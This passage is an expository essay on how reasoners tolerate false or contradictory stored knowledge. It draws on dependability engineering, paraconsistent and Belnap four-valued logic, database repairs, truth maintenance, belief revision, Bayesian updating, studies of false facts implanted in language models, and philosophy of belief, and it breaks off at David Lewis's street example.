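# Fault tolerance of reasoning to errors in stored knowledge

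## What counts as an error in stored knowledge, and what counts as tolerating it?

Fault tolerance is an idea from computer engineering, where it means that a machine keeps doing its job when something inside it goes wrong. The same idea applies to knowledge. Databases, people, animals and artificial neural networks all store information and later reason or act from it, and any store of useful size contains false items. These usually do little harm. Someone who has the wrong year for the Battle of Hastings can still cook, drive and do long division. But in some reasoners one false item ruins nearly everything, and the problem is to find out what separates the two cases.

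"Stored knowledge" means whatever a system retains and reasons from, true or false. (Philosophers usually reserve "knowledge" for what is true. Engineers who speak of a "knowledge base" do not.)

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) give the engineering definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures despite faults. By these definitions, a false item in a knowledge store is an error that may never produce a failure.

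### Four ways to end up at a closed bridge

A delivery firm's route-planning program might keep a record for every road and bridge in its district and compute each route from those records. If it sends a van to a closed bridge, at least four different things could have gone wrong.

A content error is a false item in a medium that works properly. For example, a record may read "open" when the bridge is closed, even though the disk and the program both work correctly. Someone may have typed it in wrongly, or it may have been true last year.

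Two records may contradict each other, such as when one lists a bridge as open and the other lists it as closed on the same day. One of them must be false, so the contradiction results from a content error. It is also a separate problem, because the planner must handle it and may have no way to determine which record to drop. But a false record can also be consistent with all the others, even if there are thousands of them.

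The medium may be at fault. A memory cell flips, and a correct "closed" turns into "open". Avižienis and colleagues class such events as physical faults, with deterioration and radiation among the causes. From outside, a medium fault can look exactly like a content error, but the remedies differ. A second copy on another disk exposes the flipped cell, provided the two disks fail independently. A second copy of a false record is just as false. (John von Neumann's work on reliable machines from unreliable parts dealt with faulty components, not with false records.)

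The planner can also make a mistake in inference when every record is right, for example by routing the van over the bridge even though the bridge is recorded as closed.

Tolerance to errors in stored knowledge concerns false items and contradictions. Medium faults and mistakes in inference are useful for comparison, partly because people easily confuse one kind of error with another. For example, when a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, writes a false statement partway through a long argument, it may still know the correct fact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They gave 2,500 problems to each of two small models and had a larger model find the false statement in the failed solutions and rewrite it as a separate question. The small model then had to answer that question without seeing the earlier reasoning. In nearly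 70% of the cases with such mistakes, it got the fact right, so it had the knowledge and the surrounding argument had caused the mistake.

The test relies on the larger model's judgement, and when the small model also fails the separate question, the result does not distinguish a false fact from a missing one. Still, it shows that counting false statements in a model's reasoning is a poor way to measure errors in its stored knowledge. *ReasoningLens* (2026), a system for auditing the reasoning of such models, has one category, "knowledge error", for both incorrect recall and misuse of established facts, and another for flawed inference. Most of the mistakes that Hu and colleagues found would count as knowledge errors under this scheme, although the stored fact was correct.

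The line between retrieval and reasoning is blurry. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats them as the ends of a continuum, distinguished by how much a model has to transform information to reach an answer. Most tasks need some of both.

### Three measurements

Suppose the planner with the false record has 100 trips to plan, and 8 of them would use the bridge if it were open. Three measurements are enough to determine how well the planner tolerates the error.

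In direct recall, someone queries the bridge itself, and the planner wrongly returns "open". The dependent tasks are the 8 trips whose right answers depend on the incorrect item, and the planner gets all 8 wrong. It gets all 92 unrelated tasks right.

The 8 bad trips do not show that the planner reasons badly, because any planner that works from its records will go wrong where the records are wrong. If its only record listed the bridge as open and it avoided the bridge anyway, it would have to be ignoring that record, and a planner that ignores records will ignore true ones too. It might have other evidence, such as a driver's report, but then the store holds more than the one false item. So a system that uses stored knowledge will ordinarily fail on tasks that depend on a false item. The test of fault tolerance is whether the error causes broad impairment, meaning worse performance on tasks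 that do not depend on that item.

Suppose a planner has two conflicting records for the bridge, and its programmers made it stop whenever its records are inconsistent. All 100 trips then fail, including the 92 that go nowhere near the river. This design has a reasonable basis, since in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, a rule that logicians call explosion. But the planner could instead set the bridge aside and refuse only the trips that need it.

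| Planner | Direct recall | 8 trips over the bridge | 92 other trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | "Closed" | 8 right | 92 right |
| False record | "Open" | 0 right | 92 right |
| Conflicting records, halts on every trip | No answer | 0 right | 0 right |
| Conflicting records, halts on bridge trips only | No answer | 0 right | 92 right |

The two planners with conflicting records store the same error but differ in containment, the arrangement that keeps an error from affecting tasks that do not depend on it.

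A score like this counts failures without weighing their severity. The planner that halts on everything is useless, but it doesn't send a van into the river. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor ones, so a planner can be fail-safe while tolerating nothing. A system can also tolerate errors well without being fail-safe. In September 2022 a man in North Carolina drowned after driving off a collapsed bridge while following Google Maps directions. Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the bridge had collapsed nine years earlier, and that the man's family sued, claiming that the company knew of the collapse and had failed to update its map. A wrong entry of that kind would leave almost every other route in the country unaffected, which counts as excellent tolerance by the three measurements despite the death.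 Tolerance in this sense describes how far an error reaches, but not how serious its effects are.

Deciding which tasks are dependent can be harder than the planner example suggests. If the bridge is closed, its traffic moves to the ring road and delays trips that never cross the river. Those trips are dependent if their correct schedule changes with the state of the bridge. An investigator who counted them as unrelated would find "broad impairment" that was really a consequence of the one false record. It is therefore best to decide which tasks are dependent before looking at the results.

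### Tolerating, detecting, correcting

A system tolerates an error if the rest of its work continues properly. It detects the error if some part of it registers that an item is wrong, and corrects the error if it replaces the item with a true one. These can occur in almost any combination, though people tend to confuse them. The planner with the false record tolerates its error but never detects it. The planner that halts on everything has detected a conflict but has neither corrected nor tolerated it. According to the lawsuit, people outside the system detected and reported the error, but the map stayed the same.

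Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent when it is present but undetected. They also point out that an error may never cause a failure, because the system either never needs that part of its state or overwrites it in time. For example, if no customer lives across the river, the false record can remain for decades without causing a failure.

Engineered systems often tolerate errors by detecting them and then recovering. The alternative is masking, in which spare parts or copies compensate all the time, whether or not an error has been detected. Masking can hide a gradual loss of the spares until none remain, so engineers generally combine it with detection. The lesson for stored knowledge is similar, and I think a little stronger: good performance is weak evidence that the stored knowledge is sound.

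### Weights, prompts, probes and controls

Much of the recent evidence comes from neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines model weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Training sets these weights. The network repeatedly receives an example and produces an output, and each time an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mistake. A language model is a network trained on an enormous quantity of text to continue the text it is given. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

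A language model stores whatever it has retained about a bridge in its weights, not in a separate line that reads "bridge: open". A user can also supply facts in the prompt, the text that the model receives at the time of use, without changing the weights. Researchers can therefore put a false fact in either the weights or the prompt.

Nobody can look a fact up in a model's weights, so researchers sometimes use a probe, a separate program trained to predict some property from the model's internal representations (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). For example, a probe might predict whether a statement given to the model is true. If it succeeds, the information is present in the representations, but the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from presence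 alone.

The three measurements closely resemble tests used in knowledge editing, the practice of changing a chosen fact in a trained model by directly altering some of its weights. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the original tests: reliability (the model returns the new answer), generalizability (it does so for rewordings of the question) and locality (answers to unrelated questions stay the same). Reliability and generalizability both measure recall. A later test, called portability, covers dependent tasks, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example. Suppose an edit changes the country in which jazz arose. The drummer Hamid Drake plays jazz, so the model should now name the new country when asked where his music comes from, but should still say that he plays jazz.

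*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses a finer version of the same boundary, in which facts that follow from the edit by logic or in two steps should change and independent relations should stay the same. Locality tests sample particular facts, so a model could pass them while getting worse at arithmetic. *SCAN* (2026) therefore measures general ability separately, using broad examinations.

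Dependent tasks can be quite indirect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) includes debugging tasks in which the correct fix depends on the fact, and numerical estimates that depend on it only through several steps. A model that only repeats the stated fact will do poorly on these tasks.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained language models on texts that named false capitals, such as Berlin for France. For each model, they also trained a matched control on the same texts in the same order, but with the true capitals. They then took all three measurements.

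The recall test compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and the false capital. At the highest dose, eight models gave the false capital the higher probability 95.8–100% of the time. The dependent task was a game in which a fixed program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The program's only information is the model's answers to seven questions of the form "is the capital one of these four cities?" The program picked the false capital only 2.7–21.3% of the time, which was 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than with the controls.

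Some of that gap comes from the design of the game, since the program's decoding rule can correct any single wrong answer. But the gap also exists before decoding. The smallest model recalled the falsehood almost perfectly, yet on a single question that put the true and false capitals on opposite sides, it leaned towards the false one on only 42.4% of boards. Models with truthful training did so on roughly 27–29%.

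For unrelated tasks, Tian and Rizoiu ran a separate pair of models through MMLU, an examination of about 14,000 questions across many subjects. The model with false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original model. On its own that looks like broad impairment from a handful of false facts. The control shows where most of it came from:

$$\underbrace{-4.39}_{\text{false training vs original}} = \underbrace{-4.08}_{\text{truthful training vs original}} + \underbrace{(-0.31)}_{\text{false vs truthful training}}$$

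Further training lowered the model's score by about four points even when every capital was correct. The remaining difference of 0.31 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a second pair, the model trained on a false fact about the spleen scored 8.0 points below the original model but only 0.2 below the control. Without a matched control, an investigator would have attributed the drop to the false facts rather than to the further training.

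Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the models by training them on the true capitals. Where false statements had replaced the true ones, recall recovered almost completely, with the true capital ahead in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random, while controls with the same corrective training reached 88.4%. The old false capitals don't explain these errors, because the repaired models also did badly on questions that put the true and false capitals on the same side, where believing either one leads to the same answer. They got 39.1% of these right, against 86.1% for the controls. So the correction restored recall of the capitals but left, or perhaps caused, a wider impairment. The result comes from three runs of one model, and where the false statements had stood beside the true ones instead of replacing them, most of the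 game performance survived correction.

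## Why can one contradiction ruin a logical reasoner, and what prevents it?

Explosion is the rule that led the programmers to make their planner halt when two records conflict. It can be proved in four lines. In the proof, P stands for "the bridge is open" and Q stands for any statement, such as "vans need no fuel".

1. P. (One record.)
2. Not-P. (The other record.)
3. P or Q. (From line 1. If P is true then so is "P or Q", whatever Q may be.)
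4. Q. (From lines 2 and 3. At least one of P and Q is true, P is not, and that leaves Q.)

Line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, a rule people rely on every day. If the keys are in the coat or on the table, and they aren't in the coat, then they are on the table. The four lines work for any Q, so the same steps would also prove "vans need fuel".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted explosion. William of Soissons discovered the argument above in the twelfth century. In the late fifteenth century, a school of philosophers in Cologne rejected its conclusion by denying disjunctive syllogism. Explosion became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth century, when logic became mathematical.

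This problem can arise in practice, even though no dispatcher would derive line 3, because many theorem-proving programs work by refutation. To test whether Q follows from the records, such a program adds not-Q to them and reports Q as proved if it finds a contradiction. When the records already contradict each other, the program can find that contradiction without using not-Q, so it can "prove" whatever anyone asks. A program that only looks up records never runs this search. It would return two answers about the bridge, but its other answers would be unaffected.

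Every remedy stops the proof somewhere:

| Place in the proof | What a remedy can do there |
|---|---|
| Line 1 or line 2 | Withdraw one of the records, or treat both as uncertain |
| Between lines 2 and 4 | Keep the two records out of the same derivation |
| Line 3 | Forbid the step from P to "P or Q" |
| Line 4 | Forbid disjunctive syllogism |

A logic in which explosion fails is called paraconsistent. Using one doesn't commit anyone to dialetheism, the separate doctrine that some contradictions are true, and most paraconsistent logics don't assume it.

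### A false record that contradicts nothing

The proof needs line 2. If the store holds only the false record "the bridge is open", line 3 still follows, but it cannot be used to prove that vans need no fuel unless some other record denies that the bridge is open. A set of statements is consistent if some possible situation would make them all true. A planner with this one false record has an accurate description of a possible district where the bridge is open, and it can reason about that district without trouble. But because its records are consistent, checking them for contradictions will not reveal the error.

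The damage from a falsehood depends on how much follows from it. A wrong record for one bridge spoils the trips over that bridge, while a wrong general rule, such as "every bridge in the district can carry a 20-tonne lorry", spoils many more and can be just as consistent with the rest of the store.

The planner with the false record got 92 of its 100 trips right. Suppose a clerk then enters the true record, "closed", and forgets to delete the old one. The store now has one more true record, but a planner that uses classical logic is no longer reliable for any trip.

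Keeping the store consistent would avoid this, if anyone could do it reliably. The Encyclopedia's article attributes inconsistent stores to data-entry mistakes and the use of several sources, and notes that no general algorithm exists for recognising a logical falsehood. An algorithm does exist for plain yes-or-no statements, but the obvious method is to check every combination of truth values, and 100 independent statements have about 10³⁰ combinations. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used a calculation of this kind to argue that no human being could check all their beliefs. Modern programs are often much faster than checking every combination, but not always.

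Slater (2007), in *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, quotes the logician Arnon Avron as saying that even if someone should eventually restore consistency, that takes time, and the knowledge base has to keep working in the meantime.

### Belnap's four values

Nuel Belnap designed a logic for that situation in *How a Computer Should Think* (1977). He had in mind a computer that answers questions by deduction from its database, as Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, recount. Its informants may contradict each other, and on many subjects nobody has told it anything. So each statement gets one of four values:

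| Value | What informants have told the computer |
|---|---|
| True | Only that the statement is true |
| False | Only that it is false |
| Both | That it is true and that it is false |
| Neither | Nothing |

These values describe what informants have reported. A bridge marked Both is actually either open or closed, so one of the informants is wrong. A false record that no informant has disputed gets the value True, like any other undisputed record, so Belnap's logic does not protect against errors that cause no contradiction.

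Two rules determine the values of compound statements. "Not-P" counts as told true if P is told false, and as told false if P is told true. "P or Q" counts as told true if at least one half is told true, and as told false if both halves are told false. An inference is valid if its conclusion is told true (marked True or Both) whenever all its premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* gives the full tables.

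Line 4 of the proof uses the disjunctive syllogism to infer Q from "P or Q" and "not-P". Suppose P, "the bridge is open", has the value Both, and Q, "vans need no fuel", has the value False. "P or Q" is told true because P is told true, and told false because P and Q are each told false, so its value is Both. "Not-P" is also Both. The two premises are therefore told true while Q is not, so the inference fails. The conflict about the bridge doesn't affect the statement about fuel or the one about the ring road, which stays True if its record said so.

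Disjunctive syllogism works in ordinary life because learning that the keys aren't in the coat rules out the coat. If a knowledge store may contain both "in the coat" and "not in the coat", finding the second entry no longer rules out the coat.

Omori and Wansing (2019), in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic*, trace the system to the work of three logicians. Belnap worked on the underlying logic in his 1959 dissertation, Timothy Smiley showed that four values were enough, and J. Michael Dunn found the interpretation in which truth and falsity are independent, so that a statement can have both or neither. Dunn also objected to explosion on philosophical grounds. On the textbook view, "it is raining and it is not raining" has the same truth conditions as "2 + 2 is 4 and 2 + 2 is not 4", since both are false in every possible case. Dunn thought that they describe different situations, neither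 of which can occur, and that a good theory of meaning should distinguish them.

*Relevance Logic in Computer Science* describes a more practical version of the complaint, made by Shapiro and Wand in 1976. In a question-answering program, "if A then B" also serves as advice to check A when trying to find out whether B holds. This advice is worthless if A has nothing to do with B, and the worst case is when A is a contradiction.

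Belnap's remedy blocks much useful reasoning. Classical logicians read "if P then Q" as "not-P or Q". On that reading, modus ponens, the step from P and "if P then Q" to Q, is a form of disjunctive syllogism, so it fails too, as *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) points out. A planner with the rule "if the bridge is closed, take the ring road" could not apply it. Because validity depends on form, the inference is invalid for every bridge in the district, including the many on which all informants agree, and not just for the bridge with conflicting records.

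Logicians have repaired this by adding a separate "if" connective. Antunes and Rodrigues use a version of David Nelson's logic N4, which supports modus ponens and still tolerates contradictions. *Belnap Dunn Logic and Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases with Null Values* uses another extension, which has only familiar classical connectives and a notion of consequence very close to the classical one. Without such additions, the four-valued system is mainly useful as proof that contradictions can be contained, because it is too weak for a task like planning a delivery round.

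### Reasoning from consistent parts

Another approach keeps classical logic but limits which premises it uses together. *On Inference from Inconsistent Premisses* (Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor, 1970) proposes forming every maximal consistent subset of the premises, then reasoning classically within each one. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent group of premises that would become inconsistent if any of the others were added.

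With the premises "the bridge is open", "the bridge is not open" and "the ring road is open", there are two such groups. Each contains the premise about the ring road and one of the two about the bridge. "The ring road is open" follows from both groups, so the planner can rely on it. "The bridge is open" follows from only one. Lines 1 and 2 of the proof never appear in the same group, so the proof cannot reach line 4.

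The result depends on how the premises are divided into records. Suppose one record reads "the bridge and the ring road are open", and the only other record reads "the bridge is not open". Each record now forms a group by itself, and that the ring road is open no longer follows from both. Nothing contradicts this fact, but it is lost because it shares a record with one that is contradicted. A database designer who wants errors to stay local should therefore store facts in small pieces.

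In some systems that rank their records, a conflict at one rank makes the program ignore everything at that rank and below, including facts unrelated to the conflict. Logicians call this the drowning problem. *Four-Valued Logics for Reasoning* presents a method that avoids it, and also relates four-valued reasoning to reasoning from maximal consistent subsets.

Database researchers use much the same idea, called a repair, which Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki introduced in *Consistent Query Answers in Inconsistent Databases* (1999). A repair is a database that obeys all the rules and differs as little as possible from the original. If only deletions are allowed, the repairs are the largest sets of the original records that obey the rules.

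Suppose a database has three records: Ann is in Paris, Ann is in Rome, and Bob is in Oslo. If a rule allows each person only one city, the database has two repairs, one that drops Rome and one that drops Paris. Both keep Bob in Oslo. A cautious program accepts a statement only if it holds in every repair. A still more cautious program reasons only from the intersection of the repairs, meaning the records that all of them share.

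| Statement | Holds in at least one repair | Holds in every repair | Follows from the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is in Paris | Yes | No | No |
| Ann is in Paris and in Rome | No | No | No |
| Ann is in a capital | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob is in Oslo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Ann is in a capital" holds in every repair because Paris and Rome are both capitals. It doesn't follow from the intersection of the repairs, which contains no record of Ann and yields only Bob's city. Which answer is better depends on how the conflict arose. If one of Ann's two records is right, the intersection loses a true conclusion. But a conflict proves only that at least one record is wrong. If both are out of date and Ann is in Lyon, a program that accepts whatever holds in every repair will wrongly conclude that she is in a capital.

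The two methods also differ in computing time. With 20 people in Ann's position there are 2²⁰ repairs, about a million, and with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. A program doesn't always need to list them. To see whether Ann must be in a capital, it can check that every city recorded for her is one. But some quite simple questions connect the conflicts of many people, and answering these is coNP-complete in the size of the database, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In this example, a program can compute the intersection quickly by sorting the records by person and dropping everyone with more than one city.

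### Boundaries drawn in advance

Finding the consistent parts of a knowledge base after a conflict appears takes a lot of computation, but people can also divide the knowledge beforehand. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in logical form. It grew to millions of assertions, and its builders gave up on keeping them all consistent. They divided the knowledge into microtheories, which are groups of assertions that share a setting or a set of assumptions.

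In Cyc, a microtheory about the real world can include the assertion that vampires don't exist, while one for Bram Stoker's novel includes the assertion that Dracula is a vampire. A user asks a question within a particular microtheory, and Cyc reasons from the assertions in that microtheory and in the more general ones it inherits from. Two microtheories can therefore contradict each other as long as no question uses both.

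Physicists have worked in a similar way without software. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, require an orbiting electron to radiate. The Encyclopedia's article on paraconsistent logic uses this as its example of an inconsistent theory from which nobody drew arbitrary conclusions.

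Inheritance weakens boundaries of this kind. Almost every question in Cyc draws on the most general microtheories, so a false assertion in one of them can affect reasoning nearly everywhere. The boundaries also don't isolate two contradictory assertions from each other if both are in the same microtheory. Someone also has to decide which microtheory each new fact belongs in.

The problem occurs at a greater scale in knowledge graphs, the collections of linked facts behind many search and reference services. A graph that contains only positive statements, such as "Ann lives in Paris" and "Ann lives in Rome", cannot contradict itself until someone adds a rule. Wikidata, the graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, has many rules like "one value only", but generally uses them to flag suspicious entries without removing them. Editors can keep both statements, attach a source to each,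 and mark one as preferred or deprecated.

In graphs with stricter rules, a few repeated modelling mistakes can cause millions of contradictions. Existing tools could already find a smallest set of statements that produces a given contradiction. In *Analysing Large Inconsistent Knowledge Graphs Using Anti-patterns* (2021), Thomas de Groot, Joe Raad and Stefan Schlobach replaced the particular names in these sets with variables to group contradictions of the same shape. They ran the method on collections of up to 28 billion statements. Grouping makes correction more practical, because an editor can fix a modelling mistake once instead of correcting each contradiction it causes.

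### Withdrawing an item and what rests on it

A program can easily delete a false record, but finding the conclusions it has drawn from that record is harder. If these conclusions stay in the store, the error still affects the store after the record is gone. If the program discards everything it has concluded since the false record came in, it also loses many sound conclusions.

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that solves this by recording a justification for each conclusion, which lists the statements it rests on. Every statement is either "in" (currently believed) or "out". When the program finds a contradiction, it follows the justifications back to the underlying assumptions, marks one of them "out", and then rechecks which statements still have support. Designers of newer systems often call such records provenance.

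The example below uses four assumptions: M, that the map record is right; C, that a notice from the council is right; V, that the van leaves at nine; and F, that the ferry is running.

```
M                            -->  bridge open
C                            -->  bridge closed
bridge open  +  V            -->  delivery by ten
F  +  V                      -->  delivery by ten
bridge open + bridge closed  -->  contradiction
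```

Doyle's program traces the contradiction back to M and C. If it puts M out, "Bridge open" loses its only support and goes out as well. "Delivery by ten" rested on the bridge, but it can also rest on the ferry, so it stays.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) avoids having to choose straight away. Instead of marking statements in or out, the program labels each one with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it:

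| Statement | Supporting assumptions |
|---|---|
| Bridge open | {M} |
| Bridge closed | {C} |
| Delivery by ten | {M, V} or {F, V} |
| Contradiction | {M, C} |

The program records {M, C} as contradictory and never again reasons from both together. It can keep both {M, V, F} and {C, V, F} and immediately determine that the delivery arrives by ten in either case. These two sets are Rescher and Manor's maximal consistent subsets, which the program has already worked out. The worst case is again exponential, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ combinations.

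Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed a more abstract theory of withdrawal in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), which founded the field of belief revision. In their theory, a reasoner's beliefs include everything that follows from them. Giving up "the bridge is open" therefore takes more than deleting that sentence, since it may follow from "all bridges in the district are open". The reasoner considers the largest subsets of its beliefs from which the sentence doesn't follow, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. To accept a new sentence, it first gives up the sentence's denial in this way and then adds the new sentence.

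These rules always accept new information, so a false report can displace a true belief. The theory also needs a consistent starting point. If an inconsistent set of beliefs includes all its classical consequences, it contains every sentence, so all such sets are identical. The Encyclopedia objects that reasonable people hold inconsistent beliefs all the time. For example, the careful author of a long book believes each claim in it, but also believes, from experience with books, that at least one is false.

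### Which premise is to blame?

These systems can all establish that M and C conflict, but none can determine from the conflict alone which one is false. Belief revision "selects the best of them" using a ranking that someone has to supply.

The same difficulty arises when a reasoner tests its beliefs against the world. Suppose a van should arrive by ten if the bridge is open, its recorded speed is right, the driver takes the planned route and the depot's clock is correct. If the van doesn't arrive by then, logic implies only that at least one of these four premises is false, which leaves 15 possible combinations of true and false. Philosophers associate the problem with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

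Scientists also have to work out which assumption is wrong when a prediction fails. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, which others named Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein replaced in 1915. The reasoning was sound both times, and the failed predictions alone didn't show that the theory was at fault in one case but not the other.

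Probabilities at least give a reasoner a way to spread the blame. Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a belief H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly an observation E favours H over its denial. If a false belief has a probability of 0.99, its odds are 99 to 1. An observation that favours the alternative ten to one reduces the odds to 9.9 to 1 and the probability to about 0.91. A second, independent observation of the same strength reduces the odds to 0.99 to 1 and the probability to just under one half. A third such observation reduces the probability to about 0.09, so the reasoner recovers quickly. Because this process doesn't need a contradiction to start it, it is the only remedy here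 that also works on a false belief that is consistent with the rest of the stored knowledge.

If the belief starts at exactly 1, the probability of its denial is zero. Multiplying zero by ten any number of times still gives zero, so the belief never changes.

Probabilities also resolve the problem of the author with the long book. If the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.37, so the author can consistently be confident of every claim and still expect a mistake. But a complete table of probabilities for n yes-or-no statements has 2ⁿ entries, so practical systems avoid needing the full table by assuming that most statements don't influence each other directly.

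How Bayes's rule distributes blame is less comforting. Reduce the late van to two premises, the record that the bridge is open and the recorded speed of the van, and assume that the van arrives on time only if both are right. The bridge is in fact closed and the speed is in fact right. Before the trip the planner gives the speed a probability of 0.80. What happens next depends on how sure it was of the bridge:

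| Confidence in the bridge record before the trip | Probability afterwards that the bridge record is wrong | Probability afterwards that the speed is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

In the last row, the planner keeps its false belief and nearly abandons a true one, about the speed of the van. The 92 trips that never go near the river depend on that speed, so planning for them gets worse too. The false belief impairs planning broadly even though it contradicts no other record and every step of the reasoning is correct.

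More varied evidence corrects the error. If the same van makes a trip that avoids the bridge and arrives on time, the recorded speed must be right, so only the bridge record can explain the late delivery. Even a planner that started with a probability of 0.999 that the bridge record was correct will reach this conclusion. A planner that started at 1 has now observed two things that its beliefs make jointly impossible, so applying Bayes's rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

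## Why does a false belief not spread through a whole human mind?

People have far more beliefs than the delivery planner has records, and some of those beliefs contradict each other. Someone with contradictory beliefs can still get to work, cook dinner and hold a sensible conversation. Perhaps people find most of their errors in time, or something stops them from spreading.

People certainly can't find them all by exhaustive checking, as Cherniak showed in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988). He imagined a computer that tests n independent beliefs for consistency by going through all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, the lines of a truth table. The computer checks a line in roughly the time that light takes to cross a proton, at a rate of 2.9 × 10²³ lines a second. It runs for 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed:

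$$2\times10^{10}\ \text{years}\times 3.15\times10^{7}\ \tfrac{\text{seconds}}{\text{year}}\times 2.9\times10^{23}\ \tfrac{\text{lines}}{\text{second}}\approx 1.8\times10^{41}\ \text{lines}$$

The computer has just enough time to finish the table for 137 beliefs, which has about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, but not the table for 138, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more beliefs. Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind holds three million items, counting words, facts, memories, goals, and perceptual and motor patterns.

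Faster methods exist, but even a perfect check would miss a false belief that is consistent with all the others. So checking can't be the main reason most errors do little harm.

### Failure amplifiers and quarantines

Cherniak compares a computer's disk with the program stored on it. The cells of a disk are nearly independent, so an engineer can test a disk by sampling its cells, and a bad cell corrupts only the data it holds. The steps of a program depend on each other, so one mistake can affect everything after it. Beliefs resemble the program, because people draw conclusions from them and then use those conclusions as premises. Cherniak calls such a system a failure amplifier.

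Suppose Maria wrongly believes that her colleague Tom has left the firm. She might conclude that his project has no leader, that it will finish late and that she should warn the client. Each conclusion is a new false belief with consequences of its own.

A simple model gives an idea of how far this can go. Suppose that every false belief could lead directly to five more, and that Maria draws each of these conclusions with probability q. One error then produces 5q further errors on average at the first step, (5q)² at the second, and so on. As long as 5q is below 1, the expected total, including the original error, is

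$$1+5q+(5q)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-5q}$$

If Maria draws 10% of the available conclusions, the total is 2. At 19% it is 20, and at 20% or more it has no limit. The model leaves out the chance that a conclusion conflicts with something Maria knows and makes her reconsider. Still, it shows why a false belief may do much less harm to a reasoner that draws few conclusions than to one that draws somewhat more.

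People draw only a few of the conclusions available to them. They also keep beliefs in separate compartments and often fail to combine beliefs from different ones. Cherniak argues that both habits quarantine errors, though philosophers tend to treat them as failures of rationality. The habits also explain why a contradiction in someone's beliefs doesn't lead them to infer every other claim, which logicians call explosion.

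His argument rests on an analogy with software, and he offers no measurements of how far errors spread in people. He gives a good reason why a mind would benefit from compartments, but little evidence about what they are or where their boundaries lie.

### The case for a single web

W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a field of forces that experience touches only at the edges, and later to a web. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) turn this metaphor into a testable theory of how beliefs are stored. In this theory, a person has one store of beliefs, which holds each belief once. Revision takes account of the whole store, and when one belief changes, the others adjust to stay consistent with it. The more other changes a revision would require, the more strongly people resist it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't claim that any philosopher accepted all of this,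 and scholars disagree about whether Quine was describing human psychology.

A good reason to think that a person's beliefs form a single web is that anything they know can turn out to be relevant to anything else. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reject the web, but they give an example that supports it. Someone who learned about pop music and fossils from the same friend will doubt what they learned about both if they discover that the friend is a liar. A theory that puts beliefs in separate stores has to explain how the doubt spreads from one store to another.

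Connections between beliefs also help people find errors. If Maria sees Tom at his desk, she can give up her belief that he has left, and she should then give up her belief about his project too. Cherniak accepts this point and compares a connected system of beliefs to a spider's web that registers a disturbance anywhere in it.

Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how anyone can tell what another person believes. Suppose a man says that it is raining, wants to stay dry, has an umbrella in his hand and doesn't open it. Doing this once would only be odd, but if everything he did were like this, nobody would have grounds for saying that he believed it was raining. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, anyone who ascribes a belief to a person has to make it fit, by standards of rationality and consistency, with everything the person says and does.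 So a mind may contain some contradictions, but they have to be exceptions.

### Lewis's street and railway

The main rival to the web is fragmentation, the view that beliefs are in separate groups, only some of which are active at a time. Its best-known example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who lived in Princeton. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), reports that he used to believe three things:

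1. Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
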